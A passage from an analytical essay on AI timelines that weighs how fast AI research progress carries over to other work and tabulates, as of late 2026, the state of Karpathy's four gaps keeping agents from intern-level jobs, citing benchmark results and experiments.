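Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. If AI could build its own successors without people in 2027, it would be surprising if it took another 23 years to outperform accountants and lawyers. Someone who accepts both dates must think that progress in AI research carries over very slowly to other work. Whether it does is a factual dispute, similar to the one between Karpathy and Patel over how quickly a very capable AI would change the economy.

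### Karpathy's four gaps

Karpathy gave Patel four reasons why nobody would yet hire an agent as an intern. The table marks a gap as closed if employers would no longer choose a person because of it, and as narrowed if agents have clearly improved but still fail at work an intern could do. The evidence is weakest for multimodality (the ability to handle images, sound and other input besides text) because few of the results above measure it separately.

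| Gap in October 2025 | State in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Narrowed | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on unfamiliar games, and agents improved Karpathy's own training code. But in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did the engineering and showed poor judgement about the research. |
| Multimodality | Narrowed, on thin evidence | Agents can work through websites in a browser, which used to defeat them. But one of the two rejected papers had no figures in its main text, where the original authors' paper had 15. |
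| Computer use | Narrowed | Agents submitted papers to websites and collected replies by email. But the best system in June fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. |
| Continual learning | Open | Notes let an agent keep simple rules from one day to the next, and small experimental models have learned new skills with little forgetting. None of those experiments comes close to a year of varied work. |
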